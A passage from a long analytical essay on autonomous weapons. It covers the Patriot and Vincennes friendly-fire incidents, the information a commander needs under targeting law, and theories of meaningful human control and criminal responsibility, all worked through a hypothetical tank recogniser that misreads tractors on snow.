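The evidence is better for the operators' difficulties than for a steady decline in human control. The catalogue relies partly on press releases and marketing material, which may overstate what a system can do. As Bode and Watts acknowledge, it also can't show under what rules units actually use these systems. They chose their cases because the outcomes were disastrous, so the cases can't show how often crews exercise control successfully. Human control over Patriot also increased in one respect.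 After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. But getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley says that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight", and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

The rival explanation is that training and procedures were at fault. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned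 rules, training, communications, routing or IFF. People also make such mistakes without an automatic weapon. In a third incident in 2003, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the failures of 2003. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". But his team had already warned that the crews in the test were not reaching the required standard, so we can't tell from the test whether good training would have prevented the errors. The request to release the software mostly left these problems out. In 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in two earlier tests.

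The Army now has trainees practise incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them how to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses were not substantially longer, that operators still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. So the explanation that poor training caused the incidents has never been properly tested. It is also discouraging that, in the decade after its weapon killed three friendly airmen, the Army could not provide the training its own investigators wanted, and planners should probably assume that crews will get less than excellent training.

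The two explanations overlap, because automation raised the standard of training crews needed. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Hawley's laboratory recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. Hawley has since come to doubt that any training could be enough. The general who asked for his investigation described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are bad at such work.

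*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem to how militaries buy and develop software. Its cases include Patriot, the Vincennes, and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

### Drones, loitering weapons and the limits of the record

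In many later incidents, it is hard to establish whether automation was involved. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran first denied this, then admitted it. Many of the other details depend on the account of an Iranian commander, who said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to act. The Tor-M1 has an automatic mode, but it is unclear whether the crew was using it. Bode and Watts think they were not, because airliners and cruise missiles fly too differently for the software to have confused them.

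The same uncertainty affects loitering weapons and drones that steer themselves in the last seconds of an attack. A manufacturer's claim that its drone recognises vehicles does not establish that a crew used the function in a particular strike, or that the software rather than the crew picked the target. Video of a hit rarely proves either, since a remote pilot could have flown the same approach. To compare such a strike with the loss of the Tornado, an investigator would need the drone's record of its modes, the version of its software and an honest account from the crew. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, witnesses from both countries and the co-operation of the army that fired, but investigators of a strike on an enemy will rarely have all of these.

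### Who knew what

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers or testers knew | The computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, and its missile criteria were broad | In automatic mode, a launcher made ready could fire at once | Track numbers could pass from one aircraft to another |
| Operators knew | A missile symbol was approaching and nothing had answered the IFF challenge | The launchers were on standby, but the director didn't know or forgot what "ready" would do | The aircraft was not answering, and they thought it was descending |
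| Neither knew at the time | The Tornado's IFF had failed | The missile track was false | How well a crew would read Aegis in combat |
| Changed afterwards | Launchers on standby, training on similar incidents, British work on IFF checks and warnings | Air Force permission for every launch | Redesigned displays |

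## What targeting law requires an attacker to know

The Vincennes's crew had the airliner's altitude on their own screens and misread it. The commander in the snowy valley lacks a fact that her supplier recorded in a test report and never sent her. Targeting law judges an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. How this standard applies is fairly clear for a number on the attacker's own screen, but much less clear for the test report.

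The main rules are in Articles 48, 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I. Most of their content is also customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC set it out as numbered rules in a 2005 study. For the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, match the two sets:

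| Rule | Protocol | Customary rules | What the attacker has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51(2) | 1, 7 | Is this person or object a lawful target? |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Articles 51(4), 51(5)(a) | 11–13 | Does the attack aim at a specific military objective, and can the attacker limit its effects? |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive for the military advantage? |
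| Precautions | Article 57 | 15–19 | Is there anything else feasible that would confirm the target or spare civilians? |

### The facts behind each rule

A tank is a military objective by its nature, so choosing tanks as a target category raises no problem under the principle of distinction. But the commander needs to know which other objects the weapon will classify as tanks. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but this doesn't establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. He contrasts Israel's Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with image recognition. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile ones and dives on a match, so it recognises a target by the feature that makes it a target. The other weapon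 would rely on learned visual features that are only a proxy for the target category, so its user would have to know how closely the two correspond. If the valley recogniser looks for dark shapes on pale ground and the commander doesn't know it, she will think she is attacking only tanks when she is also attacking tractors.

An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. To judge this, the commander has to know where the weapon will search, for how long, and how it performs on what it will find there. If it searched the whole valley in snow, about 84% of the recogniser's detections would be something other than a tank. A commander who believed the "98%" figure could launch an attack that mostly hit civilian objects while thinking it was precise.

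The experts Bruun and colleagues consulted disagree about how specific the objective has to be. Some think the law requires one particular target, while others accept a class of targets. The United States holds that a commander may use a weapon against targets she didn't know about when she activated it. Even so, she has to know whether the weapon will keep to its class of targets and its area.

Missing facts can distort both sides of the proportionality comparison. The expected civilian harm depends on how often the weapon picks the wrong object and how large its warhead is, and the military advantage depends on how many tanks it will find. If snow made the recogniser miss more tanks and mistake more tractors for tanks, a commander with only the dry-weather figures would overestimate the advantage and underestimate the harm, so a disproportionate attack could look acceptable.

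The duty to take precautions requires the most detailed knowledge. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander can't choose sensibly between this weapon and a guided missile unless she knows that snow affects only one of them. If she doesn't know that the weapon does not respond to an abort command in its last eight seconds, she may also accept a risky launch because she expects to be able to stop the dive.

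In November 2022, participants in a SIPRI workshop of legal experts listed what the user of an autonomous weapon should know:

1. the kinds of people or objects it could attack in that place and period;
2. what influences whether and when it attacks;
3. what in the surroundings could affect how it works;
4. how and when the user can intervene;
5. anything else that bears on whether the attack is lawful;
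6. the risk of error, malfunction and misidentification.

The handbook in the valley lists range, endurance and an average hit rate, which answer the sixth item poorly and the others hardly at all.

### The reasonable commander

The law sets no maximum failure rate. An attacker is judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators discover later. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a US tribunal tried at Nuremberg. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, illustrates the rule with an infantryman and a pilot. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can't, so the law requires less of him.

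This doesn't excuse an attacker who avoids finding out the facts. The Protocol protects people whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, whatever he believes. In the case on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. According to Sari, they looked for credible intelligence to support it and found none.

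Countries differ on how sure an attacker has to be. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Under Britain's manual, a possible civilian gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting it wrong.

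### States outside the Protocol

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Türkiye have not. Customary law still binds them, so their commanders also have to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

The remaining differences could matter when an attacker lacks knowledge. The Protocol places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while the ICRC's general customary rule on precautions doesn't specify who must take them. The "slight doubt" standard comes from the ICRC's commentary on a text that the United States and Türkiye never accepted, so it has even less weight for them than for the parties that reject it. American policy partly compensates for this. Sari notes that the first precaution in the US Department of Defense's law of war manual is to review the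 accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target.

The obligations depend on which state carries out the attack, not which state built the weapon. A Norwegian commander using a Turkish weapon has to comply with the Protocol, even though Turkey is not a party to it and is bound by customary law instead.

### Does "available" cover what the company knew?

On a narrow reading, information is available to a commander only if she has it or could get it from where she is. On a wide reading, the attacker is the state, so she is answerable for anything the defence ministry holds or could have demanded from its supplier. No court seems to have chosen between the two readings.

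Britain's declaration on joining the Protocol supports the narrow reading, since it refers to information reasonably available to the people responsible for the attack. Other authorities that Sari cites put more weight on the organisation behind those people. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp argues that states have a duty to develop that capability in line with their resources. A commentary on the Protocol describes a continuing duty to collect, evaluate and disseminate timely target intelligence.

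These authorities are about intelligence on targets, and none mentions a weapon's test results. The difference is small when a weapon identifies its own targets, because Sari treats checking the reliability of information as part of verifying a target, and in the valley that information is the recogniser's label. A ministry that knows the recogniser mistakes tractors for tanks is in much the same position as one that knows an informer is unreliable.

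If only the commander's own knowledge counts, a ministry could keep its attacks lawful by leaving information out of its manuals. If the state's knowledge counts against her, she could be at fault because of a document she had never heard of. The most sensible solution is to judge the commander and the state separately, the commander on what she knew or could have found out, and the state on what its officials knew and whether they tried to tell her. This isn't settled law, but it fits the common view, reported by Bruun and colleagues, that several people can owe precautions in the same attack. Britain's manual extends the duty from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier with any discretion over how to carry out an attack.

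Participants in the SIPRI workshop generally accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions does not, on its face, cover a weapon's development. Some thought design still matters because the Protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Others regarded a built-in safeguard as just another feature for the commander to consider when choosing a weapon.

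A commander who has a reason for doubt and time to resolve it almost certainly has a duty to ask about the weapon. She has to do everything feasible to verify the target, and few precautions are more feasible than a phone call. She may have no reason to doubt, but anyone who is told that a camera-based weapon is "98% accurate" can ask where and in what weather. Kwik warns in the Lieber Institute's article that a commander planning her next attack can't scrutinise half a dozen accuracy metrics. She could still ask where the weapon was tested and what it got wrong. If nobody answers, she has done her part by asking, but she should treat the lack of an answer as a reason for caution.

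### One road, three briefings

Suppose 20 tanks have stopped on a stretch of road in the snowy valley and will attack a town in two hours. About 20 farm vehicles are on the same stretch. The commander has ten of the weapons and can confine them to the road. She also has a reconnaissance drone, a line to a technical desk at the ministry, and a missile crew who could reach a nearby ridge in an hour, at some risk to themselves.

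At the rates used earlier, the recogniser would detect 95% of tanks and wrongly flag 2% of other objects on dry ground or 10% on snow. With snow on this road, it would correctly flag 19 tanks and wrongly flag two farm vehicles, so about one strike in ten would hit a farm vehicle. On dry ground, about one in 50 would.

| Briefing | What the commander is told | Wrong strikes she should expect | Wrong strikes in fact |
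|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | "98% accurate" | She can't tell | About 1 in 10 |
| Full | Both error rates, tests mainly on dry ground, five of 50 farm vehicles on snow flagged as tanks | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Failure withheld | 95% and 2%, "tested in summer and winter", no known failures | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 10 |

If she has only the 98% figure, she may not launch yet. The figure would be about right for this road in dry weather, because half the vehicles on it are tanks, as were half the objects on the test range. But she doesn't know that, and she doesn't know about the snow. She has two hours to spare, so she can call the technical desk and send the drone. If she launches without doing either, she has probably broken the duty to do everything feasible to verify her targets, even if every weapon hits a tank, because the duty concerns her conduct and not the result.

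If the tanks had already been firing on the town, with nobody answering at the desk and the missile crew too far away, far fewer precautions would have been feasible, and a launch confined to the road might have been lawful. Her superiors failed her in either case. Issuing a thin handbook does not by itself clearly breach any article of the Protocol, but any staff officer who helped plan this attack and had the fuller figures shares the duty to verify.

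With full information, she may go ahead with the attack if she uses what she has been told. If the drone shows that all but two of the farm vehicles have left, the expected rate of wrong strikes falls to about one in 100, and a launch would be easy to justify. If the 20 vehicles are still there, she should send the missile crew instead, unless the danger to the crew makes that impracticable.

The decision is hard if the farm vehicles stay and the crew can't go. Each strike would then be about 90% likely to hit a tank, and about one of her ten weapons would hit a farm vehicle. That likelihood easily passes Norway's test, is arguable under the French and Spanish one, and fails the ICRC's. She also has to weigh the probable death of a farmer against stopping 20 tanks before they reach a town. Many commanders would reasonably think this harm wasn't excessive. If she decides in good faith, nobody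 has clearly broken a rule, unless the law that binds her requires more certainty than she has. She should leave a margin, though, because five errors in 50 trials are compatible with a true error rate above 20%.

**Failure withheld.** Suppose she asks the technical desk about snow, and an official who has read the annex tells her there are no known problems. The farm vehicles are still on the road and the missile crew can't get through. She launches, expecting one wrong strike in 50, and the fourth weapon kills a man on a tractor. She has probably broken no rule, because she asked the right question and relied on an answer she had no reason to doubt. But if the drone shows her the burning tractor, she has new information and has to stop launching until she understands what happened.

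The state is in a worse position than its commander. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that an unintended incident does not violate the law if no one intended or foresaw the error that caused it and the attacking side took due care. In this case someone foresaw the error and hid it. If the official's knowledge counts as the state's, neither condition holds, and the state has probably failed to take feasible precautions even though its commander took them. The official has personally broken the duty to take precautions only if he helped plan or decide on the attack, and answering the commander's question may count as helping. If the company had concealed the result from the ministry as well, the state could more plausibly claim to have taken due care. The targeting rules are not addressed to the company's engineers, whose possible criminal liability is a separate matter.

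### Do critics ask more than the law does?

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects users can't sufficiently foresee "would most likely be unlawful". A few participants in the 2022 workshop went further, arguing that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment is indiscriminate however one uses it, because nobody can assess it any longer.

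The strongest argument against a blanket prohibition on unpredictable weapons is that the law sets no general standard of predictability and the danger depends on where the weapon is used. A weapon that behaves oddly over an empty stretch of sea may endanger no civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* therefore asks whether a weapon is "predictable enough" for a particular mission. The argument succeeds, but the commander still has to know how bad the surprises could be. If the weapon relies on machine-learned target recognition that has not been tested in similar surroundings, there may be nobody who can tell her. She could then use it lawfully only where even its worst plausible behaviour would cause no more than acceptable harm.

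In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics exaggerate how much human understanding the law requires. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he surrenders by recognisable acts such as raising his hands, so a machine that recognises objects and gestures can make many of the distinctions the law requires. Heller concedes that a human would do better in some harder cases, such as seeing that children with realistic toy guns are playing, but he doubts that an exhausted and frightened soldier would see it.

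Heller also cites an experiment in which naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in a simulator. The officers neglected how common each kind of threat was and how reliable their sources were, and the experienced officers did no better than the trainees. He therefore prefers "meaningful human certification" to meaningful human control. Under certification, people would decide calmly, before the battle, which targets are lawful and whether the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers would.

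But calm deliberation doesn't help if the facts are missing. The person who certifies the weapon needs the snow result as much as the commander does, and a wrong certificate would affect every launch that relied on it. Heller's evidence has the same gap. He cites, as one example of machine recognition, a program that sorts photographs of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy. We can infer as little from that figure about performance on a battlefield as we can from "98% accurate" about performance in the valley. He also claims that a tiny, precise drone would always be proportionate if its users directed it at military objectives, because the expected civilian harm would be zero. But the expected harm is zero only if the drone never picks the wrong person.

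*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the bolder argument that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. In its main example, an enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians. The attacker can bomb the building and kill everyone in it, or send in a small armed drone. He knows that the drone mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. The article concludes that he is directing his attack at the command centre whichever weapon he uses, that the civilian deaths are incidental, and that the law requires him to choose the drone because it kills fewer people.

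The strongest reply comes from Sari's account of verification, in which the duty to verify attaches to the particular person or object that the weapon selects. The drone selects people one at a time, so the cleaner with the mop is its target, not a bystander. If the bomb and the drone were the only options, it would still be perverse to insist on the bomb. But the example works because the attacker could lawfully have destroyed the building with everyone inside, and the farm vehicles on the road are not inside anything that the commander could lawfully destroy. The attacker in the example was also very well briefed, because he needed the facts about mops and telephones to predict how many civilians would die.

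Sari himself disagrees with the ICRC. As he reports its 2026 position, humans must make the legal assessments themselves, before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. He objects that before activation there is no particular object to assess. If a weapon chooses its own targets, some of the verification has to happen inside the machine after launch.

He doesn't think this frees users from their duties. Civilian harm depends on what surrounds the actual target, so a full proportionality assessment also has to wait until the weapon has chosen it. He considers bringing a human back into the decision, which would slow the attack, and automating the judgement, which current AI can't do well enough. The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

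The ICRC could reply that if nobody can finish the assessment before launch, and machines can't owe legal duties, then users should launch only where every likely strike would be lawful. It wants limits on targets, areas and durations for this reason. The two positions are closer in practice than they seem, because a weapon that breaks off its attack at any risk to civilians would also be of little use outside fairly empty places. On Sari's view, the commander still needs to know just as much about the recogniser, because the recogniser carries out part of her legal duty.

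Kwik asks less of the commander and more of the state. Programmers, reviewers and commanders would all work from the statement of conditions mentioned earlier, which he calls the weapon's "intended operational environment". His example is "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". A commander who stays within those conditions can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment.

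This division of work is sensible, and it would have given the commander who received only the figure most of what she lacked. But it depends heavily on how the statement is worded. "No extreme weather" leaves unclear whether a clear morning after a snowfall is within the limits. If the statement is false, as in the third briefing, it will lead her to trust the weapon in the very conditions where it fails. Kwik could fairly answer that the state is then at fault, which gives the commander a defence but doesn't help the farmer.

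Bruun and colleagues find agreement that users need some knowledge of the weapon, its surroundings and its likely effects, but not certainty. They find no agreement on how much doubt is too much, and they do not set a standard themselves. One could object that this gives a commander little to act on, and that a manual could satisfy most of the workshop's six items with phrases like "may degrade in adverse weather". Others object to any fixed standard because commanders need flexibility in battle. Bruun and colleagues recommend that states work through specific scenarios together. Those scenarios would have to specify what the user has been told, because the weapon, the road and the snow are the same in all three briefings.

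## Control and responsibility when knowledge is divided

In the last of the three briefings, an official at the ministry's technical desk knew that the recogniser mistook tractors on snow for tanks, and the commander knew that there were tractors in the snow. Together they had every fact the army needed to stop the launch, but a weapon killed a man on a tractor. One could say that the army collectively knew enough to control the weapon, or that nobody in it knew enough, because neither person had both facts.

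Dividing up knowledge can work. When artillery fires at a target its crews can't see, a forward observer watches the target, the crews know their guns, and a third group turns the observer's map reference into settings for the barrels. This works because each group gets the facts it needs in a form it can use, and because the observer sees where a round lands and corrects the next one. By contrast, the snow result never reached the person whose decision it would have changed, and nobody can correct a loitering weapon's aim after it has exploded.

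### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known philosophical account of the problem. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. In that theory, responsible people decide in a way that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to help someone in the street but can't leave the house isn't responding to reasons in the right way. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but the way he decides isn't his own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he knew what he was relying on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the way people decide, and derive two conditions for control from this.

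Under the condition called tracking, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a system under human control would behave differently if children walked up to its target. A program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can fail this condition. It checked for snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Even its correct answers therefore didn't depend on the animal, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The humans whose reasons matter can be designers or legislators rather than operators, and their aims can be bad, since control doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well.

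Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink earlier.

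Suppose an engineer understands the recogniser but regards attacks as the army's business, while the commander accepts that she will answer for the attack but has been told only that the recogniser is 98% accurate. Each meets half of the tracing condition. If neither is in a position to meet the other half, the condition fails, which seems right. But the company could formally satisfy it by having the engineer sign a statement accepting responsibility for misidentified targets, even though the commander would know no more about the recogniser than before.

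Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could rightly reply that a weapon that attacks tractors fails to track the relevant reasons, whoever has signed. But it would fail in the same way if the commander had been fully briefed, so applying tracking to the whole organisation is more helpful. The ignorant commander fails this test, as she failed Nozick's test of knowledge, because she would have launched whatever the engineers had found in their tests on snow. An army could test itself this way in an exercise by planting a fault in a test report and seeing whether anyone changes a plan.

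Responsibility also depends on who is "in a position to understand". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he doesn't and then can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they let him down, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make his check impossible. By this reasoning, the commander should ask about snow, and if the technical desk gives her a false answer, responsibility moves to the desk.

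### Where control could lie

Several proposals give control to different people in the organisation, and all of them have trouble with the snow result.

Trabucco argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that experts should trace the human judgment embedded in a weapon through its entire life cycle. On this view, designers control a weapon by building limits into it, planners control it by deciding where and when to use it, and the last person in the chain may add very little control. Pilots of some crewed aircraft already add little. The military researcher Merel Ekelhof has described a pilot who bombs a compound at night through thick cloud. Other people have chosen the target, checked that it is lawful and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies within range and releases the bomb, which steers itself by GPS. If humans control this attack, most of the control lies with the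 air force as a whole.

Many people can influence a weapon without anyone controlling it. The designer who sets the recogniser's threshold can't call off an attack, and the planner who could call it off may not know the threshold exists. Defenders of life-cycle control reply that planners should join the design team, so that each side learns what the other needs. This would help, and might well have raised the question of snow. Such a team is harder to arrange when the weapon comes from another country or when the planners change jobs every two years.

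Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* combines proposals from 2013 to 2021 into a sequence of steps for the person who decides whether to use an autonomous weapon. She first learns about the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact. She then decides whether to use it and, if so, limits its targets, area and time. These steps let her predict what the weapon will do, which makes it fair to hold her to account. Kwik calls the decision whether to use the weapon the ultimate form of control. A commander who doesn't understand the software can compensate with tighter limits, for example by confining the weapon to an empty stretch of sea. Kwik's sources disagree about whether someone must also be able to intervene after launch, and he leaves that question open.

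Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, reaches a similar view after attending targeting courses and exercises and talking to more than fifty military practitioners. NATO targeting is a six-phase cycle in which staff set objectives, choose and approve targets, and match a weapon to each before an attack. By her account, intelligence staff arguably do 85–90% of this work. Autonomous technology could reduce human control over the cycle, or increase it by giving people a better picture of the battlefield.

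A commander can only compensate for gaps in her knowledge that she is aware of. The commander with the 98% figure thinks she understands her weapon, so she has no reason to restrict it as the baffled commander does. A referee of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* raised a related worry, that Kwik may underestimate how much of a black box AI is. Ekelhof's cycle also works best for targets that people have already found, whereas a loitering weapon finds its own targets after most of the cycle is over. Kwik accepts that much of his sequence depends on earlier design and testing. He could add that a commander should treat any condition missing from her handbook as untested, a rule that would have kept the weapon out of the snowy valley. Applied strictly, however, the rule would prevent the weapon's use almost everywhere, because no handbook can list everything the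 weapon might encounter, such as a stained-glass window.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human to fill three roles: catching the weapon's mistakes (a "fail-safe actor"), being someone a court can fairly hold to account (an "accountability attractor"), and ensuring that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decision to kill (a "moral agency enactor"). By default, a human would choose the target, at level 1 or 2 of their scale. States could agree on exceptions according to what a weapon attacks, where, and how it works. For example, they might accept level 4 for a system that only shoots down incoming shells, while learned behaviour or long loitering would count in favour of more control.

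A person can be held accountable without knowing anything useful. If an army puts an untrained operator in front of an "approve" button, prosecutors have someone to charge, but he will catch few mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this arrangement because they require all three roles to be filled together. That is a good requirement, but it means the levels of control aren't enough on their own. An operator who picks from the recogniser's list of suggestions is at level 2, but he may still pick a tractor if nobody has told him that the recogniser is unreliable in snow.

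*Meaningful Human Command* proposes that commanders give their directions ahead of time, on the model of an advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. After careful thought, a commander would authorise certain actions in certain future circumstances. The weapon could then act faster than any human could follow.

A familiar weakness of patients' directives is that people sign them without foreseeing the illness they eventually get. A military directive would have the same problem if nobody considered snow when writing it. But there is time to consult the designers while a directive is being written. It could also require the weapon to break off in any situation the directive doesn't cover, if the weapon can recognise such a situation. The valley recogniser couldn't, because it would classify the tractor as an ordinary tank.

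Some critics doubt that any of this amounts to control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about combining "two agencies essentially foreign to each other", because people may understand a fast machine too late to stop it. In the case of weapons, critics worry that people come to interpret the battlefield in the machine's categories and at its speed. An operator who approves a box labelled "tank" may be adapting to the machine more than directing it.

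This criticism seems right about an operator who has eight seconds to decide, but exaggerated for a commander who has two hours. Officers have long relied on maps, radar screens and reports whose categories other people chose, and they still make their own decisions. Critics can reply that a label also affects which questions a commander thinks to ask. But she can learn to ask where a label came from, as she would with an informer's report.

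### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a human contributes. Suppose a machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a person then decides whether to attack. If an observer who knows the machine's classification can always predict the decision, the person contributes nothing. The less predictable the decision, the more the person contributes.

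They measure unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is whether an attack takes place, the human share is:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

H(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, and H(*Z*|*Y*) is what remains of it once the classification is known.

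Suppose the machine advises attacking half of the objects, and the operator follows its advice 95% of the time, whichever way it goes. Half of the objects are still attacked overall, so H(*Z*) is one bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. Other rates of agreement give the following shares:

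| How often the operator follows the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer simulate operators who make the best use of their information. They find that the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. The share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, partly because the model ignores time. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

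The model is useful against an army that claims human control because an operator approves everything. But it doesn't measure whether the operator makes good decisions. The table's first row could describe an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin, and that operator would get the highest score. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would still score zero.

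The road with 20 tanks and 20 farm vehicles shows the same problem. In snow, the recogniser flags 19 of the tanks and two of the farm vehicles. The operator's share is about 0.24 whether he stops only the attacks on the two flagged farm vehicles, or stops only the attacks on two of the tanks and lets the weapons hit both farm vehicles.

Their simulations also assume that the operator knows how accurate the machine is, which he doesn't when there is a knowledge gap. An operator who believes the handbook's figure of 98% accuracy will defer more, so his share of responsibility will fall for a reason unrelated to his ability. Douer and Meyer accept that this is a best case and suggest testing what happens when people misjudge the machine. The rest of the responsibility, 0.71 in the example, goes to the automation, which can't be held accountable. The formula leaves out the designers who set the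 machine's threshold and the commander who ordered the launch. It also gives an average over many decisions in stable conditions, so it can't settle who was to blame for one attack.

### What a court would need to prove

Even if the attack that killed the man on the tractor was unlawful, that alone doesn't make anyone a criminal, because criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act.

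The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have generally read that phrase as requiring near certainty. If each of ten dives has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a farm vehicle, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. A commander who knew this and launched anyway might still not meet the ICC's standard for intent and knowledge.

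Other courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one. It excluded negligence, where someone should have known about a risk but didn't. Someone who didn't know about a risk can therefore be guilty of carelessness rather than a war crime, and may be punishable only under military discipline or national law.

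Many writers fear a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person had done it deliberately, but nobody has the state of mind needed for a conviction. Some of these cases are accidents, like a brake failure that nobody could have predicted. Cases are more worrying when several people each knew some of the facts, and a single person who knew them all would have been reckless to use the weapon.

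The usual argument for the gap, as Kwik describes it, is that the programmer may know about the fault but is too far from the attack, while the commander is close to it but can say that she didn't foresee the malfunction. He replies that a commander who has followed his sequence will have the necessary knowledge, and that if she then recklessly uses a weapon unsuited to the place, her decision causes the violation. This reply works well for a careless commander, but not for one who followed the sequence, asked about snow and got a false answer, because she still didn't know.

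### The operator and the commander

An operator who sees a farmer on a tractor, has time to stop the dive and lets it continue has little excuse. If he has read that the system mislabels one in ten farm vehicles on snow and doesn't bother to look at the picture, he may be reckless. Having only eight seconds to act makes recklessness harder to argue, however. If nobody has warned him and he believes the label, he has made an honest mistake, which excuses him under the Rome Statute if it means he lacked the required intent or knowledge.

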